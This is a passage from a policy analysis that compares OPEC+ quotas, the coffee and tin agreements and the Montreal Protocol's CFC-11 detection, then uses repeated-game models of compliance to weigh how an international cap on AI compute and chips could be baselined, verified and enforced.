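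The two estimates differ by about 480,000 barrels a day, or 12 percent of the lower one. That gap is larger than the UAE's excess over its old quota on OPEC's figures, and larger than the average 10 percent by which OPEC's main members exceeded their quotas in Colgan's study. The estimates differ this much even though oil is bulky, has been traded for over a century, and leaves the Gulf in ships visible from space. Drafters of a limit also have to specify which liquids count. The IEA's figure for September rises to 5.3 million barrels a day if it includes condensate, a very light oil, and other liquids.

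The UAE left the group two months into the war. Leaving freed it to pump more oil, but at first the closure of Hormuz forced producers to shut wells. The EIA estimated that in May, the UAE's first month outside the group, these shutdowns would cut production by 1.35 million barrels a day in the UAE, 3.29 million in Saudi Arabia, 3.19 million in Iraq and 1.98 million in Kuwait. Only the UAE and Saudi Arabia could send crude around the strait.

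Analysts disagree about what drove the recovery. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad told Reuters that leaving OPEC had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects gave more weight to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbors did.

Comparing the UAE with those neighbors helps a little to separate the causes. In September every Gulf member of OPEC+ except Oman was pumping below its quota, so quotas were not limiting their output. Among the Gulf producers hit by the war, only the UAE had recovered enough for its old quota of about 3.45 million barrels a day to matter. It could have recovered to that level as a member, so only the output above it can be an effect of leaving. That effect is at most 470,000 barrels a day on OPEC's figures and at most about 950,000 on the IEA's. It is probably smaller, since the IEA thought the UAE was overproducing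 even as a member, and high wartime prices would have tempted it to overproduce more.

The UAE's exit gives the remaining members more bargaining power within the group. Tamas Varga, an analyst at the brokerage PVM, expects those with spare capacity to demand larger quotas or threaten to leave too. The UAE can also now try to replace any oil that OPEC+ withholds to support the price.

### A baseline for compute

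A cap on each party's total stock of chips would need a baseline. One of several in the oil record is what each party owned on a given date. Suppose two governments have 4 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, and announce that in a year they will freeze the total at 5 million and divide it in proportion to what each then holds. If the smaller party buys another million in the meantime, it will own a third of the combined stock, and its allowance will rise from 1 million to about 1.67 million. The larger party's will fall from 4 million to about 3.33 million. The larger party can prevent this only by buying more chips too. If both double their stocks, they end up with the allowances they started with, and each has to scrap or switch off half of its chips.

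Developers can probably respond faster than oil producers did. A new oil field takes years to develop, but a buyer with money and a finished building can install chips within months if the factories can supply them. Developers would then place record orders during the year of negotiation.

A compute baseline that measured use would have the same fault as OPEC's October 2016 production baseline. Parties would raise their baselines by running their chips at full capacity during the measuring months, on useless jobs if necessary, and this would be easier than inflating oil output because electricity is cheaper than drilling. A baseline that measured capacity and counted planned projects, as the OPEC+ review does, would reward parties for announcing projects, and companies already announce data centers that they may never finish.

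Negotiators could avoid most of this by choosing a baseline date that has already passed, because parties could not then buy chips to raise their baselines. OPEC+ did this in 2020, when it used October 2018. Negotiators would need reliable records of what each party held on that date, and sales records from a handful of chip companies might supply much of this information. A past date would also anger any party whose capacity had grown since, as it angered the UAE, and the Chinese government could object that American export controls had kept its past holdings low. Scher and colleagues' uniform ceiling on training runs avoids the problem. But their proposed limits on chip production would need a baseline if countries were to divide the permitted output, and negotiators would have to set its date before the talks became public.

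## Trade records and air sampling: coffee, tin and ozone-depleting gases

Coffee-importing countries, unlike oil-importing ones, helped enforce the producers' quotas. When export quotas were in force between the mid-1960s and 1989, customs officers in the United States and Western Europe turned away coffee that lacked the right papers, even though the quotas raised coffee prices at home. The tin agreement relied on a manager who bought surplus metal, and in 1985 he ran out of money. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits gases harmful to the ozone layer, relies on each government's own reports, but scientists can compare those reports with measurements of the gases in the air.

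Trade records cannot show goods that crossed a border under false papers, and an air sample cannot show which factory released a gas.

### Coffee: certificates at customs

The main exporting and importing countries signed the first International Coffee Agreement in 1962, after several years of falling prices. The United States bought about half of the world's exported coffee at the time. It accepted higher prices mainly because it feared that poor growers in Latin America would follow Cuba into communism.

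The members' council estimated how much coffee the importing members would buy at an acceptable price and divided that amount among the exporters. The 1983 agreement, reproduced in FCDO (1986), also split annual quotas into quarters and provided for changes when prices moved. Exporters received 70 percent of the total according to past exports and 30 percent according to the stocks they held. The share based on stocks rewarded countries for storing coffee they could not sell, much as OPEC's baselines rewarded members for idle wells.

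Each shipment to an importing member needed a certificate of origin, which customs officers collected for the International Coffee Organization in London. From the late 1960s exporters also had to attach stamps, and each country received only enough to cover its quota, so a country that oversold would run out.

American customs officers could not refuse coffee shipments until Congress passed a law in 1965, three years after the agreement was signed. In its report on the bill, the Senate Finance Committee explained that certificates would let the organization detect quota violations and help exporting countries police themselves. The bill also let the president limit coffee imports from countries outside the agreement. Because importing members could restrict these purchases, a grower country gained little by staying out.

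The weak point was coffee sold to buyers outside the agreement, such as the Soviet Union and much of the Middle East. These sales did not count against an exporter's quota, so countries with a surplus sold it there at whatever price they could get. The 1976 agreement, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1976), barred exporting governments from adopting measures that would let non-members buy on better terms than members. But the clause allowed for "normal trade practices" and did not bind private traders.

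By the late 1980s non-members sometimes paid half the members' price for coffee, or less. If members paid $1.20 a pound and non-members 60 cents, a trader could make up to $79 on a 60-kilogram bag by buying it at the non-member price and bringing it into a member country with forged or reused papers. People in the business called such beans "tourist coffee".

American roasters also resented the cheap sales, since they were paying far more than buyers in the Soviet bloc for the same beans. Quotas based on past exports kept them from buying as much mild arabica as their customers wanted. In July 1989 the German trading firm Bernhard Rothfos declared that the agreement had "failed because it was unable to adapt to changing market conditions", according to Global Coffee Report. By then the US government was less worried about communism in Latin America, and Brazil would not accept a smaller share.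 The council suspended the quotas that month and never restored them. The United States left the organization in 1993.

The table gives annual averages of the organization's composite price, which combines several types of coffee.

| Year | Average price (US cents per pound) | Export quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 141 | in force |
| 1985 | 133 | in force |
| 1986 | 171 | suspended from February |
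| 1987 | 108 | restored in October |
| 1988 | 116 | in force |
| 1989 | 92 | suspended from July |
| 1990 | 72 | none |
| 1991 | 67 | none |
| 1992 | 53 | none |
| 1993 | 62 | none |
| 1994 | 134 | none |

Coffee prices roughly halved, from an average of 130 cents in the three full years with quotas to 63 cents from 1990 to 1993. Part of the drop was a one-time effect, because exporters could now sell the stocks they had built up under the quotas. The weather mattered as much as the agreement did, since drought in Brazil caused the high price in 1986 and frost there caused the one in 1994.

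The quality of the trade records also depended on the quotas. Under the agreement text in Irish Treaty Series (2007), importing members did not have to demand certificates when quotas were not in effect, although they were supposed to help collect them. Anyone using these records to study the quotas therefore has better data for the years with quotas than for the years without.

### Tin: a buffer stock that ran out of money

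The tin agreements began in 1956 and also included both producing and consuming governments. The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong* explains that their council set a floor price and a ceiling price, and that a manager ran a buffer stock, a reserve of metal and cash. He bought tin when the price neared the floor and sold it when the price neared the ceiling. If his purchases were not enough, the council could limit each producer's exports.

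A buffer stock can smooth a price that rises and falls around a stable level. If the price floor is too high, the manager keeps buying and never gets to sell. By the early 1980s the tin council was defending such a floor. Demand was weak because can makers had switched to aluminum and thinner tin coatings.

Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Bolivia mined more than 80 percent of the world's tin, according to Multinational Monitor (1982), a much larger share than OPEC+ has of crude oil, which is less than half. But Bolivia refused to join the sixth tin agreement in 1982, and so did the United States, the largest consumer. The American government also owned about 190,000 tons of tin and was legally required to keep only 42,500 tons for emergencies. The other 147,500 tons exceeded a year's world consumption, which Multinational Monitor put at 142,000 tons. Selling it all at once would have ruined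 the price, but even gradual sales added to the surplus.

The high price then encouraged new mines to open. Brazil, which was not a member, raised its output from about 7,000 tonnes in 1980 to about 26,000 in 1985. To offset the added supply, the members had cut their permitted exports by almost 40 percent by 1983. Smugglers evaded the quotas by carrying ore from Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia to Singapore. Consuming members had no certificate system for turning away smuggled or Brazilian tin.

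The manager kept the price up with borrowed money. He pledged the tin he owned as security for bank loans and signed contracts to buy more later. According to SUNS (1987), the dollar fell against sterling in 1985, which cut the sterling value of his tin, and the lenders began to press him. On October 24 he told the London Metal Exchange that he could not pay. McFadden reports in *The Collapse of Tin* that member governments did not approve more money.

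Mallory, in *Conduct Unbecoming*, puts the council's liabilities at £900 million, or $1.4 billion. Alan Clark, the British trade minister, told Parliament that gross commitments were above £800 million (Hansard (1986) has his statement). The figures in SUNS show what the larger sum consisted of:

bank loans: £340 million

contracts to buy 63,504 tonnes at about £8,900 a tonne: £565 million

total: £905 million

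The council's loss was smaller than its debts, because it owned tin and would receive more under its contracts. When the price soon fell to about £5,500 a tonne, the roughly 62,000 tonnes in the buffer stock were worth £342 million, about as much as the bank loans. The contracts obliged the council to pay £565 million for metal worth £349 million, a shortfall of £216 million. Nobody could have sold all that tin at £5,500, though, because the stock and the contracts together came to more than 125,000 tonnes, most of a year's consumption.

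Talks with the creditors broke down in March 1986, although Clark said Britain had been ready to pay its share. The creditors sued, and in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the member governments were not liable for the council's debts. The creditors settled for £182.5 million.

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) argues that a commodity agreement must set realistic prices and control most production to survive, and its summary expresses doubt that many can. The conditions are connected. The members controlled most production in 1982 but lost that control partly because their price made it profitable to open mines elsewhere.

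### How the Montreal Protocol counts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits two quantities for each country:

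production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Consumption in this sense is the supply that reaches a country in a year. A government can calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerator owners. Because one country's export is another's import, every ton traded between members appears in some member's total.

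The unit is a ton weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from a kilogram of a gas with that from a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have a value of 1, while CFC-113 has 0.8. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tons of CFC-11 and 5,000 tons of CFC-113, and its factories turn 1,000 tons of the CFC-113 into other chemicals. Those 1,000 tons don't count, so its production is 10,000 + (4,000 × 0.8), or 13,200 weighted tons. If it also imports 2,000 tons of CFC-12 and exports 3,000 tons of CFC-11, its consumption is 13,200 + 2,000 − 3,000, or 12,200 weighted tons.

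The weights let a country choose which gases in a group to give up first, as long as the total falls. A government would normally begin with the uses that are cheapest to replace.

The protocol handles dual use by not counting ozone-depleting gases used as feedstock, meaning raw material that a chemical plant converts entirely into something else. This assumes that none of the gas leaks or goes to another buyer. That assumption looks doubtful for carbon tetrachloride (CCl4), the raw material for CFC-11. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses about 12,000 air samples to estimate that the region emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year (a gigagram is 1,000 metric tons), more than a decade after the phase-out of uses that release the gas. The samples do not show whether the gas leaked from a lawful plant or was sold illegally.

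### Baselines, trade bans and payments

Negotiators avoided most of the trouble over baselines by choosing a past year, 1986. They made one exception, for plants under construction or contract before the signing and included in national legislation before 1987. A country could add the output of these plants to its baseline if they were finished by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person.

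The original text would only have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members later sped up the cuts without a new treaty, requiring rich countries to reduce use to 25 percent of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996. For a gas already on the list, a two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for every member, including those that voted against, if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

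From 1990 members could not import the main CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The protocol also provided for bans on products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators, so a state that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992. The bans did not apply to an outside state that could prove it was keeping the limits. This exemption made the bans easier to defend as an environmental measure.

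Developing countries with low consumption received ten extra years, and rich countries pay much of what it costs these countries to switch. The protocol's Multilateral Fund had $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That is about $320 million a year. For 2027 to 2029, the protocol's expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), which reported from the members' November meeting in Kigali. The fund pays for work such as converting factories, training technicians and helping governments keep records.

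The protocol now has 198 parties. KT Press puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state around 2066 if everyone keeps complying, according to a United Nations speech published by EIN Presswire as *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*.

The treaty did not do all of this alone. American makers of spray cans had largely stopped using CFCs in the 1970s, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. DuPont was also developing substitutes, and a common limit protected that investment because the company would have lost sales if rivals had kept selling the old gases.

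### CFC-11: finding the breach

Manufacturers commonly used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production after 2006, and from 2010 the protocol banned it everywhere except for exempt uses. About 1,420 gigagrams remained in old foam and equipment in 2008. As this store leaked, emissions should have fallen slowly.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that they had risen. The researchers measured the gas at remote stations around the world, far from any factory. The basic calculation is short:

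emissions = amount in the air ÷ average lifetime − yearly fall in the amount

Between 2002 and 2012, the air contained an average of about 247 parts per trillion of CFC-11, and the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year. One part per trillion across the whole atmosphere weighs about 24 gigagrams, so the total was roughly 5,900 gigagrams. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 103 gigagrams should have broken down each year. The total fell by only about 50 gigagrams a year, so emissions must have added about 53.

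From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the fall slowed to 1.0 part a year. The same rough calculation gives emissions of about 72 gigagrams a year. Montzka and colleagues' fuller model, which covers slightly different years, gave 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about 25 percent.

A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11 by carrying less of it to the stratosphere, where it breaks down. The researchers tested this with climate models and concluded that winds might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Other evidence pointed to a new source. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent, which happens when northern emissions rise faster than the air can mix. After 2012, polluted air from eastern Asia also began to bring extra CFC-11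 to the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii.

Old foam was an unlikely explanation. It would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier, and emissions were falling in the United States, which had a lot of this foam in its buildings. The researchers also expected accidental production in other chemical processes to be small. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

Remote stations can detect a worldwide change but give only a rough idea of where it comes from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined wind models with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, which regularly receive polluted air from the mainland, to trace the emissions to their source. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and the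 increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because few stations are near enough to other industrial regions.

### CFC-11: correction

Before the second paper came out, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found users of CFC-11. They obtained evidence from eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces. According to the EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), CFC-11 was widely used in building insulation. The EIA later reported that the Chinese government had begun inspections and that the plastics industry association had launched a boycott of illegal blowing agents.

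Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams in a single year, to 52 ± 10 gigagrams in 2019. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the fall from 2014–2017 levels. The readings had returned to pre-2013 levels by the end of 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the change.

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013. By 2016, NOAA scientists were discussing at conferences why the gas's atmospheric concentration was declining more slowly. They submitted their paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018. Detection therefore took about five years, and correction took another one to two. By contrast, inspectors in Iran caught the 2019 breach of the uranium limit almost at once.

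The May 2018 paper may deserve a little less credit for the fall in CFC-11 emissions than the dates suggest. Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 can escape during CFC-11 production, and eastern China's emissions of both fell one or two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some factories may have cut back in 2017, before the findings were public.

Much of the gas remained after the breach was corrected, because most CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. The extra emissions therefore understate how much the factories made. Montzka and colleagues put unreported production at 25 to 100 gigagrams a year on average from 2013 to 2018. This production added an estimated 90 to 725 gigagrams to the gas stored in foam and equipment, which will continue to leak. The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas escapes during foam making or how much foam the companies made. Chinese inspectors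 had found little production by comparison. The air samples proved that the official records were wrong, but did not lead inspectors to most of the factories.

Detecting emissions does not always lead to their being corrected either. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The Kigali Amendment, which added such gases to the protocol in 2016, has required members since 2020 to destroy it "to the extent practicable". Emissions from eastern China fell only from 8.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2018 to 5.6 ± 0.7 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. In November 2026 KT Press was still reporting a gap between declared and measured emissions. A government can answer that it has destroyed as much HFC-23 as was practicable, whereas any new production of CFC-11 for foam was a violation.

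### Why the outcomes differed

| Condition | Coffee | Tin | Ozone-depleting gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | few | aluminum, thinner coatings | other gases for most uses |
| Buyers' reason to enforce | Cold War politics, which faded | weak | public health, and access to trade |
| Producers outside the agreement | few, and importers could restrict them | Brazil and others, with open markets | almost none after the trade bans |
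| A trace outsiders can measure | none | none | the gas itself, for decades |
| Result | quotas ended in 1989 | default in 1985 | still in force |

Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol but hurt the tin agreement. Good replacements for CFCs made it cheaper for the protocol's members to phase them out. The tin council was trying to sustain demand for tin at a high price, so every can maker that switched to aluminum added to the surplus.

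Enforcement by buyers worked for coffee as long as the largest buyer had a reason to support it that outweighed the higher price of coffee. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans were more durable because a government that applied them also protected its own industry from cheaper banned gases. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but it seems hard for an agreement to survive competition from outside producers without some control at the border.

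Compute meets only some of these conditions. Nothing replaces large numbers of chips for frontier training, so complying with a cap would cost developers more than giving up CFCs cost refrigerator makers. Chip buyers want more chips and have no commercial reason to refuse undeclared ones. Governments would need a strong security motive, and such motives can fade, as the American retreat from coffee quotas showed. Outside producers are less of a problem for compute because only a few firms make advanced chips, though a cap that raised prices would encourage others to enter, as tin prices did in Brazil. Governments could plausibly follow the coffee model by issuing a certificate for each chip and having customs officers check it at the border, which would build on existing controls on chip sales. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect than CFC emissions because it releases no gas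 that mixes into the world's air, and lawful data centers also use electricity and give off heat. The Montreal voting rule may be easier to copy than the air sampling, and it would let members lower a FLOP limit as algorithms improve without negotiating a new treaty.

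## Formal models: when keeping a limit pays

An oil quota depends on the threat that a member who overproduces today will earn less later, as in the Saudi price wars. Economists study such threats with repeated games, mathematical models in which parties face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before. Political scientists use similar models to study states that limit weapons. Researchers can use these models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether a real government meets them.

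### The compliance condition

Suppose a party earns c per period if it keeps a limit and d per period while it cheats unnoticed. After k periods the others notice and abandon the limit too, and from then on the cheater earns p per period. The discount factor δ is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that δ equals 1/(1 + R) for a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate R. A government that expects to lose power soon may use a much lower δ.

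Complying forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating brings d for the first k periods and p in all later ones:

value of cheating = [d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Compliance pays when c is at least as large as the expression in square brackets. Rearranging gives:

δ^k ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

The top of the fraction is the extra income from cheating, and the bottom is the fall in income when punishment starts. With c = 10, d = 15 and p = 5, the fraction is 5/10. If the others notice after one period, δ must be at least 0.50. If they need six periods, δ must be at least 0.89, the sixth root of 0.5. Scientists took about five years to detect the illegal CFC-11. With these payoffs and a five-year delay, a party would comply only if it discounted the future by less than about 15 percent a year.

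Ivaldi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to n firms that share a market equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market for one period and then earns nothing, so the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. Small members have the most to gain by cheating, which may be part of the reason OPEC's restraint came mainly from Saudi Arabia. The temptation is weaker in oil than these figures imply, though, because no small producer could supply the whole market.

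The condition assumes that the payoffs never change, that detection is certain after k periods and that punishment lasts forever. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) objects to the last assumption. Endless punishment also hurts the punishers, so after a breach everyone would have a reason to negotiate a new agreement. A party that foresees this will not fear the threat.

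Governments may also fail to respond at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Suppose the other parties punish only half of the cheaters they detect, and the unpunished half keep earning 15. The expected payoff after detection is then 10, the same as for complying, so the limit fails however patient the party is and however good the inspections are.

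The model is hard to test on a limit that works, because successful threats never have to be carried out. The laws of war offer some evidence, since both sides break them often enough to study. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Democracies sometimes kept to a treaty after an opponent had broken it, which the simple model doesn't predict.

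### When cheating wins a lasting lead

All of this requires p to be lower than c. Suppose instead that a cheater gains a lead the others cannot undo, so that it earns at least as much after they retaliate as it did under the limit. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of d and p. If d is above c and p is no lower than c, the average exceeds c for every δ below 1, so the party cheats however patient it is. To deter cheating, δ^k would have to reach 5/5, or 1, with p = 10, and 5/3 with p = 12.

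Faster detection helps only if it comes before the cheater has secured the lead. Suppose securing it takes six months of secret training. If inspectors find the run after three months and the other parties can still stop it or catch up, p stays at 5 and a monthly δ of 0.79 is enough to deter cheating. If they find it after seven months, no δ below 1 is enough. The time to detect and respond therefore has to be shorter than the breakout time. The negotiators approached Iran's centrifuges the same way.

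No threat of later retaliation will restrain a government that expects advanced AI to bring a decisive and permanent advantage. Its rivals would have to catch it breaking the limit in time to stop it, or offer it enough to make staying within the limit worth more than winning. One such government is enough to undo a limit between two countries, since the other has little reason to hold back if it expects to be overtaken. Lamberth and Scharre find that states have resisted limits on weapons that promise a decisive advantage, however terrible the weapons are. Most governments gave up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons.

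Suppose instead that a government expects only a temporary lead. Its rivals need six months to detect a breach and another six to catch up, during which the cheater still earns 15. This has the same effect as detection after twelve months. Keeping the limit then pays if the monthly discount factor is at least 0.94, which means valuing a payoff a year away at least half as much as the same payoff today. Many governments could meet that condition.

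Fear of the technology can also lower p. Suppose a party thinks a permanent lead would be worth 20 a month, but puts the chance of ending up with an AI nobody controls, worth 0 to everyone, at 60 percent. Its expected p is 8, and if cheating is detected after one month, it complies when δ is at least 0.71. At a 50 percent chance, p is 10 and it cheats. If the party counts the disaster as worse than 0, a smaller chance will deter it. Two governments facing the same inspectors and penalties could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

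### Punishing on a noisy signal

Parties often cannot observe a breach directly. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel in which each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a low price may result from cheating or only from a fall in demand.

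The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed share. When the price falls below it, every firm produces whatever is most profitable for itself, given what the others produce, for a fixed number of periods, and then returns to its agreed share. A firm that overproduces a little earns more now but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

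When the agreement works, no firm cheats, but price wars still happen because demand sometimes falls. The firms then punish one another even though they know everybody complied. If they did not punish low prices, firms could safely overproduce and the agreement would collapse.

Green and Porter give an example in which a price war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks. On average, the firms cooperate for 40 weeks, then fight for ten. With the payoffs used earlier, 10 for complying and 5 during punishment, a compliant party averages 9 a week. Suppose a cheater earns 15 in normal weeks but raises the weekly risk of punishment to 10 percent. It averages 10 a week, so cheating is the better choice even for a party that values the future as highly as the present. Compliance would do at least as well only if cheating raised the risk to 15 percent or more.

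The parties could instead lengthen the punishment. If it lasts 20 weeks, a party that raises the risk to 10 percent averages 8.3, no more than a compliant one does. But compliant parties then spend a third of their time in punishments even though none of them has cheated. In related work on identical firms, Porter found that the best agreement of this kind restrains output less than a monopolist would, because firms that are less tempted to cheat can be deterred with fewer and shorter price wars. By the same logic, a somewhat looser compute cap might be easier to keep than a very strict one.

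Green and Porter assume that the industry is stable over time, that output is the only thing a firm can choose (so the others cannot single out a suspect), that every firm knows the others' costs and sees the same price, and that this price is only loosely tied to what the firms do. They think the American railroads' freight cartel of the 1880s fits these conditions well. Porter's estimates from the cartel's weekly prices were close to the figures in the example, which Green and Porter treat as presumptive evidence for the model. They also concede that the model's direct applicability is "severely limited".

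A critic could read the same price record in the older way, as a cartel that repeatedly broke down and was rebuilt. A critic could also reject the idea that parties must punish everyone at once. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete with a targeted rival. Governments have more options than companies, since they can ask questions, demand an inspection or impose sanctions on a single state.

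The parties to a compute cap would react to signs such as unexplained power consumption or chips missing from a register, because no market price would reveal their combined use. The engineering studies examine how often these signs would be misleading. An inspection could settle many doubtful cases before anyone retaliates, but only if the suspected state lets the inspectors in.

### Openness that exposes a state to attack

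Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even a state that complies with a limit often refuses inspections because they reveal more than its compliance. For example, a visit that proves a base holds no banned weapons also shows inspectors how to attack the base.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher can offer a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint, or it can take costly action such as war, sanctions or building up its own arms. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, the watcher has only spies, satellites and other means of its own. A deal without inspections is possible when:

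δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − m

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, compared with the outcome after a breach. G is how much better off the first state is with the new weapon than after punishment, and m is what a period of arming costs. The left side is the most the watcher can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

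If τ is too low, the state has to open up, but not so much that the watcher learns enough to prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Monitoring therefore has a minimum level needed to deter cheating and a maximum level at which the monitored state is still safe. Suppose monitoring must detect at least 60 percent of attempts in each period to deter cheating. If the state is safe at detection rates up to 80 percent, the two can agree on a rate between 60 and 80 percent. If it is safe only up to 50 percent, no inspection plan will meet both requirements.

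The minimum monitoring needed depends on what the limit allows. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, since a few hidden weapons change the balance less. This favors caps over bans. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips adds 1 percent to a lawful stock of a million, but under a ban it would be the only cluster in the world. Caps lose this advantage if one secret training run on those chips could win a decisive lead.

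They also reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the case of the lasting lead. If monitoring is perfect and does not endanger the monitored state, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. This is because the monitoring state can pay the other for restraint, so c is not fixed. Suppose an unrestricted race would give the stronger party 12 a period and the weaker one 2, while a limit would give each of them 10. The stronger party prefers to race. But if the weaker one hands over 4 each period, they get 14 and 6, and both do better than in the race. If the stronger party could cheat for one period before being detected and still collect that period's payment, its d would rise to 19, and it would comply if δ were at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

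Such a bargain exists only if the race wastes something the parties could share. No bargain is possible if the likely winner expects to gain at least as much as everyone else loses. Coe and Vaynman also assume periods so short that one round of secret arming achieves little, so a sudden jump in AI capability would not fit their model. They leave out false alarms, and say that a modest number would not change their results but a large number would make deals harder to sustain. In the main model only one side can arm, but they show in an appendix that the results hold when both can.

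They compare the model with three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which foreign spies could count, but reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. The British opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small Britain's stocks of war material were.

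In the third set, from the Cold War, early talks on medium-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Americans eventually decided that these would expose too many of their secrets. The later treaty succeeded with narrower inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and judged from the documents how severe the conflict between openness and safety was in each. Someone who knows that a negotiation failed may be more likely to call the conflict severe. The model fits Iran's complaint that inspections help its enemies choose targets, but it does much less to explain why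 the United States left the Iranian agreement in 2018, when monitoring was working.

Other scholars think such models leave out too much politics. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, criticizes treating arms control as a mainly technical problem and neglecting relations among the leading states. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argues that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost. That answers Maurer only if the rival would accept inferiority in a treaty, as Japan did in 1922, though only for a time.

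### How many countries will join

In the main model of membership in FAO's 1995 report, Barrett asks which countries would sign an agreement that no outside authority can enforce, if each can stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint. He calls an agreement self-enforcing when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The model does not include secret cheating.

His simplest case has N identical countries that cut pollution. A country that cuts its own by q, when the total cut is Q, has a net benefit of:

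bQ − gq²/2

where b measures the benefit of each unit cut and g how fast the cost rises. A country acting alone cuts b/g. In an agreement among n countries, each member also counts the benefit to the other members and cuts n times as much.

If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting b/g, and the remaining members also cut less because fewer members benefit. The total cut falls by (2n − 2) × b/g, so the leaver loses (2n − 2) × b²/g in benefits. It saves (n² − 1)/2 × b²/g in its own costs. Staying is at least as good when 2(n − 1) ≥ (n² − 1)/2, which simplifies to n ≤ 3, regardless of how many countries there are in the world.

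Barrett works through an example with ten countries, b = 10 and g = 0.25:

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit of a member | Net benefit of an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
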